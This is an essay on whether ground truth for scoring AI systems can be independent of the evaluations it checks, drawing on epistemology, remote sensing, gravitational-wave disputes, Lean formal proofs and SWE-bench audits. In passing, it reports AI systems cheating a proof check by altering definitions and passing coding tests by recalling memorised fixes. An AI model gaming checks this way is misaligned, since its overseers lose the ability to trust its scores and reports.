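# Whether ground truth for evaluating AI systems can be fixed independently or is revised with the evaluations

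## What ground truth is and what is supposed to check it

Ground truth means the answers or values that people treat as correct when they score an AI system. A hospital that wants to know how often a program recognises tumours needs a set of scans, each with a verdict on whether there is a tumour. The score is the share of scans on which the program's output matches the verdict. The verdicts, which might come from a radiologist or a biopsy, can be wrong, so anyone who relies on the score also needs a reason to trust them. Philosophers have long disagreed about what such a reason ultimately rests on. Foundationalists hold that justification must end in something that needs no further support. Coherentists hold that standards and the judgements people make with them support and correct each other. For AI, the disagreement is over whether people can fix ground truth independently of the evaluations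 that use it or should revise it in light of them.

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Its answer key is the ground truth as the benchmark's makers recorded it, such as a letter for each multiple-choice question or, for an item that asks for software, a set of automatic tests that the software must pass. An evaluator is a person, program or model that judges an AI system's outputs. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay based on 30 months spent with AI teams, Florian Jaton distinguishes the input data an algorithm should process from the output targets it should produce. In supervised learning, where a system learns from examples that people have labelled, developers build the system with some of the targets and evaluate it on the rest. In the self-supervised learning behind most generative AI, developers use output targets only for evaluation.

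### Where the term comes from

Woodhouse (2021), in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced the expression through dictionaries, newspapers and intelligence archives. The oldest use in the Oxford English Dictionary is in a poem of 1833, where it means a fundamental truth, and the dictionary suggests a link with the German *Grundwahrheit*. The technical sense comes from remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth from aircraft and satellites. Woodhouse found it in CIA documents on aerial reconnaissance from early 1964. The authors of one document explained the term in a footnote, while those of another, a few weeks older, used it as though their readers already knew it. The dictionary's first civilian example, from symposium proceedings that appeared in 1965, concerns direct observations on a planet's surface for calibrating remote sensors. (Calibration means checking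 and correcting an instrument, or an evaluator, on cases whose values people take as known.)

The expression then spread to other fields. Woodhouse counted about 6,000 remote-sensing articles since 1965 with the term in the title, abstract or keywords, and more than 22,000 in computer science and engineering. Complaints about the term are nearly as old as the term itself. In a 1972 NASA report, Roger Hoffer pointed out that mistakes in data collection had sometimes made "ground truth" false, and he preferred to speak of surface observations.

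Woodhouse's own objection draws on the standard ISO 5725-1, which distinguishes the true value of a property from an accepted reference value. The true value may be impossible to know exactly. The accepted reference value is one people have agreed to use for comparison, and it might come from a different method or a specially prepared sample. Woodhouse considers "ground truth" a colloquial name for the accepted reference value and argues that the word "truth" makes it easier to forget the difference.

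### One test item and the grounds behind it

Crop mapping is the one case where Woodhouse thinks the term "ground truth" may be appropriate. Suppose a program classifies farm fields from satellite images, and for one field the system's answer is "wheat". The answer key has "barley", so the evaluator, here a line of code that compares the two words, marks the answer wrong. Beyond the answer and the key, there is a third level, the grounds for trusting the key. In this case, a surveyor went to the field in June, looked at the crop and wrote "barley" on a form.

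A surveyor's record is good grounds for labelling a field. The field either is wheat or is not, and Woodhouse regards close inspection by a human observer as the best available measurement of crop type. The record can still be wrong. The farmer may have replanted between the surveyor's visit and the satellite's pass, the surveyor may have stood in the neighbouring field, or a clerk may have copied the form incorrectly. In each case the program could identify the crop correctly and still be marked wrong, and the score alone would not show the mistake.

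So it is reasonable to ask why anyone should believe the form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives a principle that shows how such questions lead to more questions. To be justified in believing one thing on the basis of another, a person must (1) be justified in believing the other thing and (2) be justified in believing that it makes the first thing probable. Someone who predicts that Fred will die soon because he has cancer, but has only a hunch about the cancer, fails the first condition. Someone who sees a short line on Fred's palm and makes the same prediction fails the second, because they have no reason to connect palm lines with length of life. Many philosophers, including some foundationalists, dispute the second condition, but either condition alone is enough to start a regress.

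For the barley field, condition (1) raises the question of whether the surveyor really saw what the form records, and condition (2) that of whether surveyors can tell barley from wheat by looking. Suppose we answer the second question by pointing out that all the surveyors passed a test on labelled specimens. The answer key for that test came from a botanist, who had in turn been taught by someone else.

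### Stopping, going round or continuing

Unless people give up on the key, questions about what justifies it can go three ways. They may stop at something people accept without a further reason, for instance that the surveyor simply saw the crop. They may go in a circle, as when people trust the botanist's labels because trained surveyors agree with them, and trust the surveyors because they agree with the labels. Or they may continue without end, because each reason rests on another.

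The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus set out all three as reasons to suspend judgement in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, probably written in the second or third century CE. He argued that if every proof needs another proof, the argument has no starting point. If two claims each need the other for confirmation, neither can establish the other. And if someone stops at an assumption, an opponent who assumes the opposite deserves just as much belief. He added that if assuming something could help to prove a conclusion, one might as well assume the conclusion itself. In the field example, a benchmark maker who declares the crop to be barley without offering any support has no advantage over a rival who declares it to be wheat.

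The circular option closely resembles what philosophers call the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* states it as two questions, "Which propositions are true?" and "How can we tell which propositions are true?" A benchmark's makers face both at once, because they need a method to find out which answers are right, and an obvious way to test the method is to try it on answers they already know to be right.

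Each of the three options has defenders. Infinitists, a small group that includes Peter Klein, accept an unending series of reasons. The usual objection is that finite beings cannot complete an infinite chain of reasoning. Infinitists reply that a further, different reason can be available for each proposition a person believes.

Foundationalism is the view that all justified beliefs rest in the end on basic beliefs, which are justified without being inferred from other beliefs. Common examples of basic beliefs are that one has a headache and that black is not white. Descartes wanted foundations that were beyond doubt, but in more modest versions of foundationalism, later evidence can defeat the justification for a basic belief. The surveyor's belief "this is barley" might therefore be basic and still turn out to be wrong.

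Coherentism holds that beliefs are justified by belonging to a system of beliefs that support each other. Coherentists respond to Sextus's objection to circular justification by denying that justification passes along a chain from one belief to the next. In Laurence BonJour's 1985 version, justification belongs primarily to the whole system, and a single belief is justified only as part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* presents this version as a solution to the regress. A coherentist would ask how well the form, the specimen labels, the seed merchant's receipts and the satellite image fit together.

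The regress argument does not settle which view is right. According to the foundationalism entry, it shows at most that if anyone is justified in believing anything, then justification has foundations, and it shows this only if the circular and unending options fail. A radical sceptic can accept every step and conclude that nobody is justified in believing anything.

### Whether there is a correct answer, who can know it and what the key records

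Coherentism about justification is easy to confuse with a coherence theory of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines such a theory as the view that a proposition's truth consists in its coherence with some specified set of propositions. Supporters disagree about which set. A later edition of the entry lists, among others, the largest consistent set that people now believe and the set that people like us would believe at the limit of inquiry. The main rival is the correspondence theory, on which a proposition is true if it matches how things are.

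Modern coherentists about justification mostly accept a correspondence theory of truth or take the notion of truth for granted. They can say without contradiction that all the records fit together, that everyone is justified in believing the field is barley, and that it is actually wheat. Someone who held that truth consists in fitting those records could not say this. So a person can propose revising an answer key because it fits badly with other evidence without implying that the evidence makes the new answer true.

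Any test item also raises three separate questions: whether there is a correct answer, whether anyone has access to it, and whether the recorded answer matches it. A well-known mushroom dataset illustrates the difference. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), which uses the dataset to argue that people construct every ground truth, reports that the labels came from a field guide to North American mushrooms. The compilers sorted the mushrooms into "edible" and "poisonous", and put those of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. There is presumably a fact about what happens to a person who eats one of these unknown mushrooms, but the compilers had no access to it. Labelling the mushroom "poisonous" is a sensible precaution for cooks, but the label may be false. Nobody can now pick out the doubtful entries from the data, because the compilers did not preserve which mushrooms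 were of unknown edibility.

Woodhouse lists seven ways to define the height of a forest's canopy, including the average height of all the trees, an average weighted by trunk area, and the average height of the hundred tallest trees per hectare. Different definitions can give results several metres apart for the same stand. Until someone chooses a definition, the canopy has no single correct height, and more surveying will not produce one. The construct of an AI evaluation, the property its makers want to measure, can have the same problem. If they have not decided what "harmful" covers, the correct label for a borderline reply may also be undecided.

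Even when a correct answer exists and the instrument is accurate, the recorded value can be for something slightly different from what is being checked. Woodhouse describes a comparison of satellite and weather station readings of albedo (the share of incoming sunlight that a surface reflects) in Greenland. A station's sensor covers at most about 346 square metres, while one pixel of the satellite image covers about 214,000, roughly 600 times as much. The station readings were accurate for their own patches but up to 10% too high for the wider area, because the ground varies across a pixel. Researchers had often taken the station reading as ground truth and blamed the satellite for the discrepancy.

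### Three senses of independence

People who ask for an independent standard may mean different things. A standard has independence of origin if its makers produced it without using the system under evaluation. It has independence of justification if the reasons for trusting it do not include the evaluations it checks. It has independence of time if someone fixed it before the scoring began. A standard can have one of these kinds of independence and lack another.

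Suppose a cook weighs a stone on Monday, writes down 512 grams, and weighs it again on Friday to see whether the scale still works. She recorded the figure before the test, but it came from the scale she is testing, so it is independent in time but not in origin. The test will reveal whether the scale has drifted since Monday, but it won't catch a scale that always reads 12 grams too heavy.

Next she tries a bag of sugar with "1 kg" printed on it. The factory filled and labelled the bag without her scale, so the label has independence of origin. But if her only reason for trusting such labels is that her scale has always shown about a kilogram for them, the label lacks independence of justification, and she learns little she had not already assumed when the two agree. Finally, suppose her scale shows 970 grams and she complains to the grocer, who weighs the bag on the shop's scale and reports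 a full kilogram. His figure has independence of origin but not of time, because he obtained it after her reading and knew which number was in dispute.

Reference labels can be produced independently of a system and still contain errors related to the system's. Suppose the labels for the crop program came from analysts who looked at sharper satellite images, rather than from surveyors in the fields. The analysts never used the program, but they may mislabel the same fields because they work from similar evidence. *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024) describes this as likely in current remote sensing, where reference labels often come from finer imagery. It contrasts such labels with field observation, which draws on different features of the land.

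Shared errors, cases in which the system and the key give the same wrong answer, raise the system's score. Suppose a program labels 100 fields as wheat or not wheat and gets 80 right, so its true accuracy is 80%, while the key gets 90 right. If the key's ten mistakes all fall on fields that the program also gets wrong, the two agree on 80 + 10 = 90 fields, and the program scores 90%. If the key's mistakes are unrelated to the program's, about eight of them fall on fields that the program got right and two on fields that it got wrong. The two then agree on about 72 + 2 = 74 fields, and the program scores about 74%.

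The 2024 paper contains simulations with much better reference data, with errors of at most about 5% for either class. In one scenario, a classifier that found 85% of the true cases of water appeared to find nearly 89% when its errors tended to coincide with those in the reference data, and less than 85% when the errors were independent.

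## The argument that a standard must be independent of what it checks

When an answer key shares a system's mistake, the score gives no sign of it. Foundationalists can build an argument on this problem. It is a version of the regress argument that starts from checking:

1. A check can expose an error only if its verdict does not depend on the thing it checks.
2. A chain of checks, in which people use one standard to justify another, must end somewhere.
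3. Therefore people must be justified in trusting some standard without relying on the evaluations it checks.

### What the premises require

The premise that a standard cannot expose errors in what it depends on is true only when the dependence is complete. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and the people writing the answer key can see its answers. They copy the system's answer on 40% of the questions and work out the right answer on the rest. If they copy wrong answers as often as right ones, the key repeats about 40 of the system's errors and exposes the other 60. The system then scores about 94%, although its true accuracy is 90%. If they copied every answer, it would score 100% regardless of its true accuracy.

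This premise requires a standard to have a separate origin from what it checks, but the standard can be made afterward. The grocer who weighed the cook's sugar after she complained could still show that her scale was wrong. Fixing an answer key in advance prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit the results, but does not guarantee that it has a separate origin. Even a separate origin is not quite enough, because the key's errors must be unrelated to the system's. Making the key separately is the usual way to achieve that.

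In practice every chain of checks ends, if only because budgets are limited. For the argument to work, the chain must end at something people are justified in trusting, and this follows only if checks cannot support each other in a circle. Ruling out circular support means requiring independent justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common objection to circles, that a claim cannot help to justify itself. It could offer justification only if it were already justified, in which case it would not need the help. Coherentists reject the picture of justification behind this objection, so anyone who rules out circular support has already taken a side against them.

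The conclusion is also about justification, so separate origins alone do not establish it. A benchmark's makers could write an answer key without using any AI system, then justify it only by the fact that the systems with the best reputations score highest on it. If those systems share a mistake with the key, the mistake raises their scores and so strengthens the case for the key.

Still, this conclusion is much weaker than foundationalism. The surveyor's record of barley can reveal a mistake in the crop program without expressing a basic belief. The record can depend on any amount of botany, as long as none of that botany depends on the program's output. To show that basic beliefs are also needed, a foundationalist has to apply the regress argument again to the botany, and then to whatever supports the botany.

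### Strong and moderate foundationalism

Foundationalists disagree about how secure the stopping points must be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism* describes strong foundationalists as holding that basic beliefs are infallible (they cannot be false), indubitable (nobody can doubt them) or incorrigible (no further information can undermine them). The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that probability must rest on certainty, because an uncertain claim is acceptable only given further information, and if that information is uncertain too, it needs more in turn.

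Lewis's argument is appealing partly because uncertainty accumulates. If a label is right only when ten assumptions all hold, and each has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Mark Pastin replied to Lewis that some statements may have a probability that does not come from other statements. The arithmetic is a reason to rely on few assumptions, each well supported, but not a reason to demand certainty.

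Certainty is also hard to find. Under one definition discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a belief is infallible if holding it guarantees that it is true. "I exist" meets this definition. So does a mathematical theorem that someone believes on a lucky guess, because a theorem cannot be false, even though the guess does not justify the belief. Most other infallible beliefs would be about how things seem to a person at that moment. A surveyor might be certain that he seems to see ears of grain with long bristles, but the benchmark's makers want to know what is growing in the field, and they cannot deduce that from how it seems to him.

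In the mid-1970s William Alston, C. F. Delaney and Pastin argued that foundationalism does not need certainty. On this moderate view, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "modest", a basic belief has enough justification for knowledge without support from other beliefs, but later evidence may still overturn it. Someone who looks at her hand is justified in believing it is real, even though she would be wrong if it were a very good prosthesis.

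Alston also distinguished being justified from being able to show that one is. The grandmother may be justified in her belief about her hand even if she can offer no argument for it. This distinction helps a benchmark's makers less than it helps her, because the people who rely on a score were not in the field with the surveyor. His justification is of little use to them unless someone can show them what it was.

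### Sellars on what observation presupposes

In his 1956 London lectures, *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Wilfrid Sellars attacked what he called the Myth of the Given. One form of this myth is the idea that people know some facts without presupposing any other knowledge, and that all other factual claims are ultimately tested against these facts. McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called “Empiricism and the philosophy of mind”?*, points out that Sellars's stated target was traditional empiricism, in which experience supplies such knowledge, rather than empiricism in general.

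Sellars started with three claims that are hard for a traditional empiricist to give up:

- Anyone who senses a red patch knows, without inference, that it is red.
- Nobody has to learn how to sense things.
- People do have to learn how to know that something is red, because they need the concept.

Three claims cannot all be true: that sensing a red patch is knowing that it is red, that sensing does not have to be learned, and that knowing something is red does. If the first two were true, a newborn baby would know that a patch was red before it had learned anything. Someone who keeps the two claims about learning has to accept that sensing is not yet knowledge, and so cannot by itself be the knowledge on which all other knowledge rests.

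Laurence BonJour later turned Sellars's criticism into a dilemma about whether an experience represents the world as being a certain way. If it does not, it gives no reason to believe one thing rather than another. If it does, it may represent the world wrongly, so it seems to need justification, as a belief does. A bare pattern of colour and shape gives the surveyor no reason to write "barley" rather than "wheat". Seeing the crop as barley does give him a reason, but he might be mistaken, since some wheat has long bristles too.

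The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the best reply to the dilemma is probably to accept that experience represents the world but deny that it therefore needs further justification. In James Pryor and Michael Huemer's version, if it looks to someone as if there is a mug on the desk, that is already a reason to believe there is one, even though the appearance may be false. The Müller-Lyer illusion helps to separate experience from belief, because its two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them. It makes sense to ask that person why they believe the lines are equal, but not what grounds they have for seeing them as unequal. If this is right, the dilemma leaves room for moderate foundations, though not for foundations that are certain.

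Another of Sellars's arguments bears more directly on answer keys. Suppose Jones says "this is green" when, and only when, he is looking at something green in normal conditions. On what Sellars called the "thermometer view", an observation report is just a reliable response of this kind. Sellars thought this was not enough for knowledge, and that to know by observation that a particular thing is green, Jones must also know the general fact that such reports are a reliable sign of green things.

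That looks like another regress, because Jones presumably learned the general fact from earlier observations. Sellars answered that Jones only has to know *now* that his past reports correlated with the presence of green things. He can remember those occasions and cite them as evidence, even if he was too young at the time to know about the correlation.

A moderate foundationalist can use Alston's distinction to say that Jones may be justified without knowing anything about his own reliability. Whoever is right about Jones, Sellars's demand is reasonable for a surveyor whose records other people use as a key. Someone has to know that surveyors can recognise barley, but they could find this out from test plots sown with labelled seed, without using the crop program. Sellars's argument is therefore a serious objection to the idea that some observations presuppose nothing, but not to the claim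 that a check must be independent of what it checks.

Sellars accepted that observation has a special place. He thought that other empirical claims rest on observation reports in one way, and that the reports rest on other claims in a different way. He also thought that inquiry is rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once".

### Popper on stopping by decision

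Karl Popper agreed that checking must stop but denied that it stops at anything justified. He held that it stops at basic statements, which are quite different from basic beliefs. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, a basic statement reports that a certain thing is at a certain place and time, such as "there is barley in field 12 on 3 June". Scientists use basic statements to test theories, and other people must be able to test those statements too. Since these further tests rely on more statements, testing has no natural end, and researchers must at some point decide to accept a statement and stop. Popper held that experience can motivate this decision but that the statement cannot be justified by it, "no more than by thumping the table".

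If Popper was right, the independence argument's conclusion is wrong, because the chain ends in a standard that people have adopted rather than one they are justified in trusting. This seems open to Sextus's complaint that an opponent could just as well adopt the opposite. Popper answered that such decisions follow rules. He compared them to a jury's verdict, which jurors reach by a set procedure and a court can later quash. He thought researchers should stop at statements that are especially easy to test, and keep testing if they disagree about one. He criticised the philosopher Otto Neurath for not saying when scientists may delete an observation report that conflicts with their system. Without such limits, he argued, people could defend any system.

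A foundationalist can ask why the procedure should involve observation at all. Suppose two juries reach the same verdict by unanimous vote, one after listening to the evidence and the other after sleeping through it. Only the first verdict is worth relying on, and the natural explanation is that the jurors who listened had reasons for their decision. Popper could reply that the rules require jurors to stay awake, but that raises the question of what makes these rules good. It is hard to answer without saying that people who attend to the evidence are more often right, which is close to what a moderate foundationalist believes about experience.

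Even on Popper's account, though, the decision cannot come from just anyone. A verdict written by the defendant would be no check on the defendant, even if the court followed every other formality. So his view still has a use for standards that originate independently of what they check, although it gives up the idea that a standard needs a justified foundation. He compared science to a building on piles in a swamp, whose builders stop driving the piles deeper when they are firm enough to hold the building up for the time being.

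### Weber's detectors and the experimenter's regress

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, raised a different difficulty, that an independent check may not be available at all. His best-known case is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars, which should vibrate very slightly when a wave passes. His signals were much stronger than theory predicted. Other groups built detectors and did not find such signals.

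A group that sees no waves can conclude either that there were none or that its detector was not good enough. The obvious test is whether the detector registers waves when they arrive, but the physicists disagreed about whether detectable waves were arriving. Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress. A new kettle does not pose this problem, because everyone can tell whether the water has boiled. Collins even claimed, in a list of propositions reproduced in a University of Pittsburgh handout, that only the proper outcome shows that an apparatus is working properly, and that "other indicators cannot be found".

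The historian and philosopher of physics Allan Franklin replied that there is another indicator, because physicists can calibrate a detector on a substitute signal. They gave the bars small electrostatic pushes and checked whether the apparatus detected them. If a detector registers a push of a certain strength and then runs for months without registering anything similar, this is evidence that no disturbance of that strength and kind arrived. According to *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017), Franklin regards calibration as a reasonable way to validate results independently of their interpretation, while Collins thinks that calibration alone cannot do this and that scientists escape the circle through an agreement from outside the experiment.

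Collins responds, in notes on his research at Cardiff University, that people can dispute whether an electrostatic pulse is a good stand-in for a gravitational wave. He thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had rejected the pulses as a test. Some physicists had calibrated their bars with gravity, for example by spinning dumbbells nearby. Collins says Weber could have rejected those tests too, because a heavy object moving close to the bar pulls on it directly and does not reproduce the effect of a wave from far away.

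So calibration could not force Weber to give up. But anyone who rejects a substitute signal needs to explain how the real signal differs. Nautilus reports that Weber offered an unusual explanation of why detectors might be more sensitive to gravitational waves than other physicists believed. This would help to explain why he saw so many. Taken by itself, however, it would also mean that the other groups' bars were more sensitive, which would make it harder to explain why they saw nothing.

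Physicists could also test Weber's claim without first settling whether he had seen gravitational waves. In Collins's interviews, also on the Cardiff University site, one physicist described a plan to make a detector much more sensitive by cooling it to low temperatures. A detector that could pick up the faint waves that theory predicted would also show Weber's far stronger signals in detail, whatever they were. This test depends on the new detector responding to the same things as Weber's, but not on those things being gravitational waves.

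Collins and Franklin also disagree about how the dispute ended. Franklin, in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, dates the rejection of Weber's claim to around 1975, although Weber kept defending his work until he died in 2000. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, argued that the critics' results were ambiguous, since each experimenter might have found nothing through lack of skill. On his account, a physicist named Garwin was the first to publish an unequivocal rejection, which seemed to prompt others to do the same. Almassi (2009), in *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves*, takes a position between them. He accepts that the experiments alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but argues that physicists also had good reasons to find one side more credible.

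Calibration is not circular, even though Collins is right that it relies on an assumption an opponent can dispute. Physicists trust the size of an electrostatic pulse because of electrical measurements, and their reasons would be the same if gravitational waves did not exist. Calibration therefore has the independent justification that the argument requires. The remaining question is whether a bar responds to a wave as it does to a pulse, and physicists can investigate that separately. AI developers who hide test cases with known answers among ordinary ones face a similar question, because success on the hidden cases is informative only if those cases resemble the rest.

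### Independence within a single comparison

Under the independence argument, each comparison needs a standard that people can justify without the evaluations it checks, but it does not follow that one standard must be exempt from checking in every comparison. Similarly, if a small football club referees its own matches, each match needs a referee who is not playing in it, but members can take turns, so the club does not need a member who never plays.

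The surveyors' records might serve as the key for the crop program at first. If seed receipts later showed that surveyors often confuse barley with wheat early in the season, the benchmark's makers would have a good reason to correct the records and rescore the program. The original comparison would still have been useful, because it exposed the program's mistakes wherever the records were right. If the makers had instead changed each record to match the program only because the two disagreed, the new key could not have exposed those mistakes.

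The seed receipts could also be wrong, perhaps because a merchant mixed up two sacks. They are independent of both the program and the surveyors in origin and in justification, but this doesn't rule out a merchant's error. A strong foundationalist who wants a standard that no later evidence could overturn would need a separate argument for it.

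## How independent the available answer keys are

A strong foundationalist might look first to mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line. Other candidates for a fixed standard are software tests, answers that experts write in advance, and events that settle a forecast. Part of each check is mechanical and gives the same result whichever AI system produced the output. The rest is what a person wrote or decided, such as the wording of a theorem or the choice of what to test. Most of the errors auditors have found are in what people wrote.

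### Formal proof

Lean is a programming language in which proofs are written as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step is valid. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a benchmark of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere maintain. A system has to supply a missing proof, and its answer is correct if and only if the kernel accepts it without any axioms beyond Lean's standard three. *Formal Conjectures* calls this "an indisputable ground truth".

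That is nearly right for the derivation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, wrote in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that it expects false proofs to get through extremely rarely, although Lean surely has bugs. A system might also cheat by changing definitions that the statement relies on, and separate programs exist to catch this. But none of these checks can show that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

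Suppose someone wants to use the twin prime conjecture as a test item. The conjecture, which nobody has proved, is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. They write:

*For every number N, there are primes p and q, both larger than N, such that q − p ≤ 2.*

This does not require p and q to be different, though it looks reasonable because two large primes cannot differ by 1. A system can choose any prime larger than N as both p and q, so that q − p is 0. Euclid proved that there is always a larger prime, so the proof takes a few lines, and the kernel will accept it. Requiring p and q to be different does not help, because Lean returns 0 when it subtracts a natural number from a smaller one. For example, 11 − 17 = 0, so the system can take any two different primes above N and call the larger one p. The author has to write q = p + 2 to say what they meant.

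The kernel correctly accepts these proofs, since each one proves the statement as written. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a contributor listed common errors of this sort, including missed cases, off-by-one errors and terms that mean something unexpected in Lean's mathematical library. They added that such errors are quite frequent in well-known benchmarks, even after extensive proofreading.

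*Formal Conjectures* calls an unfaithful statement a misformalisation. Sometimes the translator gets clear wording wrong. Other times the original wording leaves out conditions that human readers take for granted, or is mistaken. Contributors have fixed 291 misformalisations in the collection. Attempts to formalise a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős showed that the published question needed several extra conditions.

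The maintainers also audited all 100 statements in a fixed test set, using manual checks, checks by language models and corrections that contributors had already made. They found 14 unfaithful statements and treat this count as a minimum. Seven differ slightly from the original but are at least as hard. Four cannot be proved as written, so no system can score more than 96%. Three are weaker than intended, so a system could get credit for proving too little. These errors remained even though outside experts had checked the initial collection before its release in 2025 and every contribution goes through human review.

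AI systems help to find misformalisations, which are formal statements that don't match their sources. AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, regularly tries to prove and disprove statements in the collection, and people who inspect its results mostly find errors of this kind. A three-line disproof of a famous conjecture, for example, is a reason to check the formal statement. A person still compares the statement with its source before changing it, so the program's result prompts a correction but doesn't determine what the correction should be.

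### Who wrote the statement that the proof proves

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

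OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It is unclear who noticed the wrong sign, because Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

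Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign in a complete formal proof of the same argument, which is a good reason to trust the formalised results more than the others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the formalised results first. Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal verification.

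Even for the formalised results, it matters who wrote the formal statements. In an announcement that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI said that for an earlier set of results the model found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. The formal statements were therefore not independent of the model, although Lean's kernel was. If a model misreads a problem, it may put the same misreading into its solution and the formal statement, and the kernel will accept the result.

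For some questions in the October release, there may be no earlier statement to compare with. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that these questions were so specialised that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's question about this, Infobae reports.

OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, had a more independent formal statement. The company announced the proof in September 2026 as a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. According to *Formal Conjectures*, OpenAI took the formal statement from the existing collection and changed only technical details such as notation. The statement therefore came from outside OpenAI's model and existed before the proof.

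A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the theorem but does not verify the paper's argument, which mathematicians have been trying to follow.

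Epoch AI had the same problem with a new benchmark of 68 unsolved Erdős problems. It took 50 of the statements from the existing collection and had an AI system formalise the other 18. These passed an initial review, but Epoch's staff are not Lean experts and were still looking for specialists to check them when the benchmark came out.

The work of formalization also limits how far formal proof can serve as a standard. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages. A later formal version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

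### Software tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI systems can fix faults in real software. Each problem is an issue that someone reported in one of 12 open-source projects and a programmer later resolved. The system gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. That fix must then pass two sets of tests that the system has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and checks that the issue is resolved. The second set passes on the old code and checks that the fix has not broken anything else.

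Writing the tests requires judgement, although running them requires almost none. The tests come from the project's original fix, and programmers usually write such tests to check one particular change, not every change that would solve the problem.

In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many of the 500 were flawed after all. OpenAI had chosen 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team verified the issues they raised. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

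In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One request was to fix pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code, because it ignored some information about data types. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer had used but the request never mentioned, so solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that nobody had requested. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

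The 59.4% applies only to problems a strong model had trouble with. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's problems. Auditing problems that a model failed is more likely to find tests that reject correct solutions than tests that accept wrong ones, so corrections based on such an audit tend to raise scores.

OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since a developer would rather blame the test than its model for a failure. In its favour, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same, rather than discarding the flawed problems and announcing a higher score.

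Another reason OpenAI gave up the benchmark was that models had learned from the answer key. The fixes had been public for years, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could, for some tasks, reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the web framework being fixed, had added this parameter around version 4.1.

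The original programmers wrote their tests without using these models, so the answer key originated independently of them. But the check also fails if a model's answers come from the key. A model can then pass the test for `edit_only` by remembering a name.

### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. The flagged tasks then went through two parallel reviews. In the first, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In the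 second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they found 249 broken, or 34.1%.

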